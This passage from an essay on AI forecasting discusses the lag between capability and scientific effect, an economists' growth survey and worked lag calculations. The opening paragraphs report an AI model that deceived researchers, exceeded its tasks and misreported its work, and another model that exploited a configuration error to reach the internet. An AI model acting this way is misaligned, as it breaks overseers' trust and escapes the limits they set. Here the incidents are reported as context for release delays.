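The developer can also cause delay by withholding a model. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks done without human help. In internal tests, the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

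OpenAI put it more mildly, saying the model had fallen short at "staying within scope and authorization" and at reporting what it had done, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Scientists can't safely leave an agent alone with an experiment for a week if it may exceed its instructions and then misreport the result.

On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it described as its most capable model for complex professional projects, including scientific work. The public therefore waited a few weeks longer than planned for an improved Astra. Outsiders never had access to the withheld GPT-6.1, so they can't tell whether the new model has all of its abilities.

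OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later, in March 2023, which was a short delay by historical standards. A delay of a few months makes little difference to a drug that needs ten years of trials, but it can determine whether a 2035 forecast comes true if the system arrives in 2034 or 2035.

OpenAI also paused the training of its most capable models in September, after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times, the company resumed training on 1 October, after cutting off internet access and tightening security, but announced this only on 23 October. Pausing training postpones the capability date, while withholding a finished model leaves that date unchanged and lengthens the deployment lag. People outside the company may struggle to tell which has happened.

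A withheld system can still speed up science if its developer publishes the results. Mathematicians had OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof without access to the model that produced it. Publishing results works for proofs, which others can check and reuse, but works less well for experimental fields, in which thousands of laboratories would want to ask the system their own questions.

Whether a withheld model counts toward a forecast depends on the forecast's wording. It can count under the AI Impacts definitions, which are about feasibility, but not under LEAP's definition of AGI, which requires a commercial product.

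### What economists expect if AI advances rapidly

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey on what would happen to the economy if highly capable AI arrived soon. Researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities ran the survey between October 2025 and February 2026. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public.

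In the survey's rapid scenario, which is close to LEAP's, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including research, by the end of 2030. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. Respondents were told that the scenarios describe capability and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay use. Economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%.

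Respondents forecast average yearly growth in US gross domestic product (GDP), first overall and then on the assumption that the rapid scenario comes true. These are the medians for 2045 to 2049:

| Group | Overall forecast | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

One extra percentage point of growth a year would make the US economy about 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast. But growth of 3.5% is below the average of about 4% from 1951 to 1973, and far below the tenfold increase in growth that some forecasters use to define transformative AI.

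Total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and equipment can't explain, is a closer measure of technological progress. It has recently grown by about 1% a year. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2040s. Using productivity growth to measure technological progress gives a compression factor of about 2.6. The comparison is rough because productivity also depends on how well firms use old ideas.

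Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by saying that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably. They also mentioned shortages of energy, chips and data centres, and trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and falling immigration. Some thought that rapid AI progress could hurt growth by causing unrest or driving many people out of the workforce.

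Slow diffusion explains the near-term forecasts better than the distant ones. Economists forecast growth of 3.3% for 2025 to 2029 if AI progress is rapid, but that period ends before the scenario's deadline, so AI would have had little time to affect growth. By 2045 the systems would have existed for at least 14 years, yet the median forecast is barely higher. Either these economists expect a lag closer to electricity's 40 years than to AlphaFold's two, or they doubt that even widely used AI would raise growth much. Jones and Tonetti's weak links would be one reason for that doubt.

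The range around the median is also wide. In the rapid scenario, the typical economist saw a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would be above 7% and a 10% chance that it would be below 1%. Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run outcomes comes mostly from different views on what capable AI would do to the economy, and less from those on how soon it will arrive.

Economists' growth forecasts can differ more because they disagree about the effect of rapid AI than because they disagree about its likelihood. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2.4% without rapid AI and 3.5% with it, but one gives rapid AI a 7% chance and the other 20%, roughly the spread among the middle half of the economists. Their overall forecasts differ by 0.13 × 1.1, or 0.14 percentage points. If they instead agree on a 14% chance of rapid AI but expect growth of 3% and 7% with it, their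 forecasts differ by 0.14 × 4, or 0.56 points.

The sample is a weak point. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, and just two of the economists came from the well-known group. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though reweighting for experience and region hardly changed the results. The forecasts also cover the whole economy, so an economist could expect a tenfold speed-up in mathematics and still forecast growth of 3.5%.

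### Five ways to handle the gap

Forecasters have dealt with the time between capability and effect in five ways:

| Method | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell respondents to ignore adoption | AI Impacts surveys | A capability date |
| Ask about capability and use separately | LEAP's questions about science | Two unconnected forecasts |
| Ask about effects, assuming the capability | Karger and colleagues | The effect if the capability arrives |
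| Add a lag distribution | The calculation in the next part | The chance of an effect by a given year |
| Model both together | Davidson's model, GATE | Dates for capability and effect, with feedback between them |

Telling respondents to ignore adoption keeps the question simple, but even if everyone complies, their answers cover only what AI will be capable of. Readers also want to know how long adoption will take, and they tend to fill in that lag themselves, often by assuming it is zero.

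If a forecaster is asked separately when AI will reach a capability and when its effect on science will follow, the difference between her two median dates isn't her median lag. She has to be asked about the lag directly. Suppose she considers three futures equally likely. The capability arrives in 2028 and the effect in 2043, or in 2032 and 2036, or in 2045 and 2046. Her median dates are 2032 for the capability and 2043 for the effect, which are 11 years apart. But the lags are 15, 4 and 1 years, so her median lag is 4 years.

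Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because a government can't learn from a bare probability whether its own decisions would change the outcome. But respondents have to imagine a world they may consider unlikely, and that world will differ from ours in more ways than its AI. An economist asked to assume rapid progress by 2030 might also assume enormous investment and a permissive government, both of which affect growth. And if the condition isn't met, which the economists considered 86% likely for the rapid scenario, nobody can score the answers.

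Forecasters can turn any forecast of AI capability into a forecast of its effects on science by adding a distribution for the lag between the two, and anyone can check the arithmetic. The usual mistake is to assume that the lag is the same whenever the system arrives. Forecasters also need precedents to estimate the lag, and both electricity and AlphaFold are poor matches for a machine scientist.

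Unlike the other methods, a joint model can include the effect of use on capability. Customers pay for AI, developers spend the money on chips, and the next system arrives sooner. But a joint model requires more guesses, and a mistake about adoption also shifts the forecast date for capability. Single decisions, such as a company shelving a release or a regulator insisting on another trial, are also hard to represent in such a model.

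### A lag worked through

A hypothetical forecast shows how much the lag can matter. A forecaster gives a machine scientist a 20% chance of arriving in 2028, 20% in 2030, 15% in 2032 and 10% in 2034. The remaining 35% covers later dates and the possibility that it never arrives. She puts the lag between its arrival and measurably faster science at 1 year (20%), 3 years (30%), 6 years (30%) or 10 years (20%).

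For each arrival date, she adds up the chances of all lags short enough to end by 2035. A system that arrives in 2028 leaves seven years, so every lag except the 10-year one counts, which gives 80%. For a system that arrives in 2034, only the one-year lag counts.

| Arrival | Chance of arrival | Chance that the lag is short enough | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| 2030 | 20% | 50% | 10% |
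| 2032 | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| 2034 | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Total by 2035 | 65% | – | 35.5% |

Her chance of faster science by 2035 is therefore about 36%, and more than two thirds of it comes from systems that arrive by 2030. If she had subtracted her average lag of 4.9 years from 2035, she would have used her probability of a system by 2030, which is 40%. That shortcut counts early systems even when their lags run past 2035, and it leaves out late systems with lags short enough to speed up science in time.

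She may also agree with Aschenbrenner that stronger systems will be easier to adopt. Suppose she keeps the same lags for a 2028 system, but raises the chance of a lag of three years or less from 50% to 65% for a 2030 system and to 75% for a 2032 system. For a 2034 system, she raises the chance of a one-year lag to 50%.

| Arrival | Chance of both, fixed lag | Chance of both, shrinking lag |
|---|---|---|
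| 2028 | 16% | 16% |
| 2030 | 10% | 13% |
| 2032 | 7.5% | 11.25% |
| 2034 | 2% | 5% |
| Total by 2035 | 35.5% | 45.25% |

The chance of faster science by 2035 rises to about 45%. It can't exceed 65%, because shortening the lag doesn't help if the system arrives too late.

Even the 45% may be too low, because the calculation includes only the first capable system. If that system arrives in 2028 and laboratories are slow to adopt it, a much better one may reach them in 2032 and spread faster. The total rises to about 52% if each first system has a successor four years later, with the shorter adoption lag assumed for that year, and the successor succeeds or fails independently of the first. Assuming independence makes this estimate too high, though, because whatever held up the first system, such as a shortage of robots, would probably hold up the next.

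Developers' safety testing could also lower the figure. If testing delayed the use of every system by an extra year, with the original lags otherwise unchanged, a system from 2034 would come too late in every case, and one from 2032 would be in time only with the shortest lag. The total would fall from about 36% to 29%. More capable systems may need longer testing, which would counteract the shrinking lag.

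The forecaster would need different lags for different sciences. Mathematicians can start using a proof within weeks, so most of the 65% might remain in a forecast for mathematics. Hardly any of it would remain for newly discovered medicines, because a drug that a machine scientist proposed in mid-2028 would, at the average pace, win approval around the end of 2038, even if it entered trials at once.
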